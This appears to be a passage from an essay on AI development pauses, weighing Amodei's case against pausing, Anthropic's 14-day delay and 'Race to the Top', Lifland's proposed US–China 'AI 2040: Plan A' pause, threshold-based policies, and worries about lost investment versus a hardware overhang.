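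Amodei calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He argues that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that AI has great benefits, and that he believes companies can build it safely. He says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, points out that the first reason seems to apply only to a pause that excludes China, and wants Amodei to say whether he would support one that included everybody. Mowshowitz also finds no explanation of why Amodei believes AI can be built safely, or why Anthropic would notice in time if it couldn't.

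Amodei also relies on what he calls a "Race to the Top". Anthropic asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices attracted them, and he says those companies then become much more interested in the practice. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman left this incentive out of their model. If it is strong, a careful leader makes its rivals safer and so can accept a higher chance of being overtaken. Amodei admits that leading also accelerates the field. Olle Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares the 14-day wait to slowing a car from 90 to 85 km/h in thick fog near the edge of the Grand Canyon, when the driver should stop.

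Lifland's group wants to pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and then negotiate. Its preferred outcome is "AI 2040: Plan A", which would delay superintelligence until 2040. Semafor describes the plan as a US–Chinese pause of frontier research for a couple of years, with elaborate measures against cheating. If negotiations fail and China seems determined to race, Lifland would have the United States resume development as slowly as it could without losing, and try to slow China down too.

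Plan A assumes that both governments would come to see continuing the race as worse than a shared delay, and that each could detect the other's cheating. Semafor's writer thinks the plan reads a bit like a fairy tale in which leaders set aside politics and greed. That may well be right about the present governments, but it isn't a reason not to try for a deal first, because Lifland has a fallback. The drawback of trying is that the opening pause uses up part of the American lead.

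In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues are not certain that the benefits of pacing outweigh its drawbacks. They would set thresholds now for dangerous automation of AI research, and slow down only if developers cross them. They also want to avoid rules that disadvantage careful companies and countries. This approach assumes that governments would recognise in time that developers had crossed a threshold and act quickly, which is doubtful if progress accelerates as fast as Lifland expects.

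Others fear that a pause would end investment in AI for good. Bostrom's list of ways a pause could backfire includes two related risks: it might cause a recession and lasting pessimism, or a short moratorium might become a permanent ban. The fear assumes that investors pay mainly for future models and wouldn't come back after the pause. Semafor's writer thinks existing AI could support years of innovation and growth if companies built more data centres to run it, in which case investors would still have a reason to spend. Anthropic's shares rose about 7% on the morning it announced its delay, but Tech Trenches notes that index funds had to buy the stock that day. Six weeks is also too short to test the fear.

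Critics can reasonably worry about either lost investment or a hardware overhang, but a single pause is unlikely to produce both, because chips pile up only if somebody keeps paying for them. If investment collapsed, developers would have little new hardware when the pause ended, and progress would resume slowly. If investment continued, progress could jump suddenly when the pause ended, but the industry would have survived.
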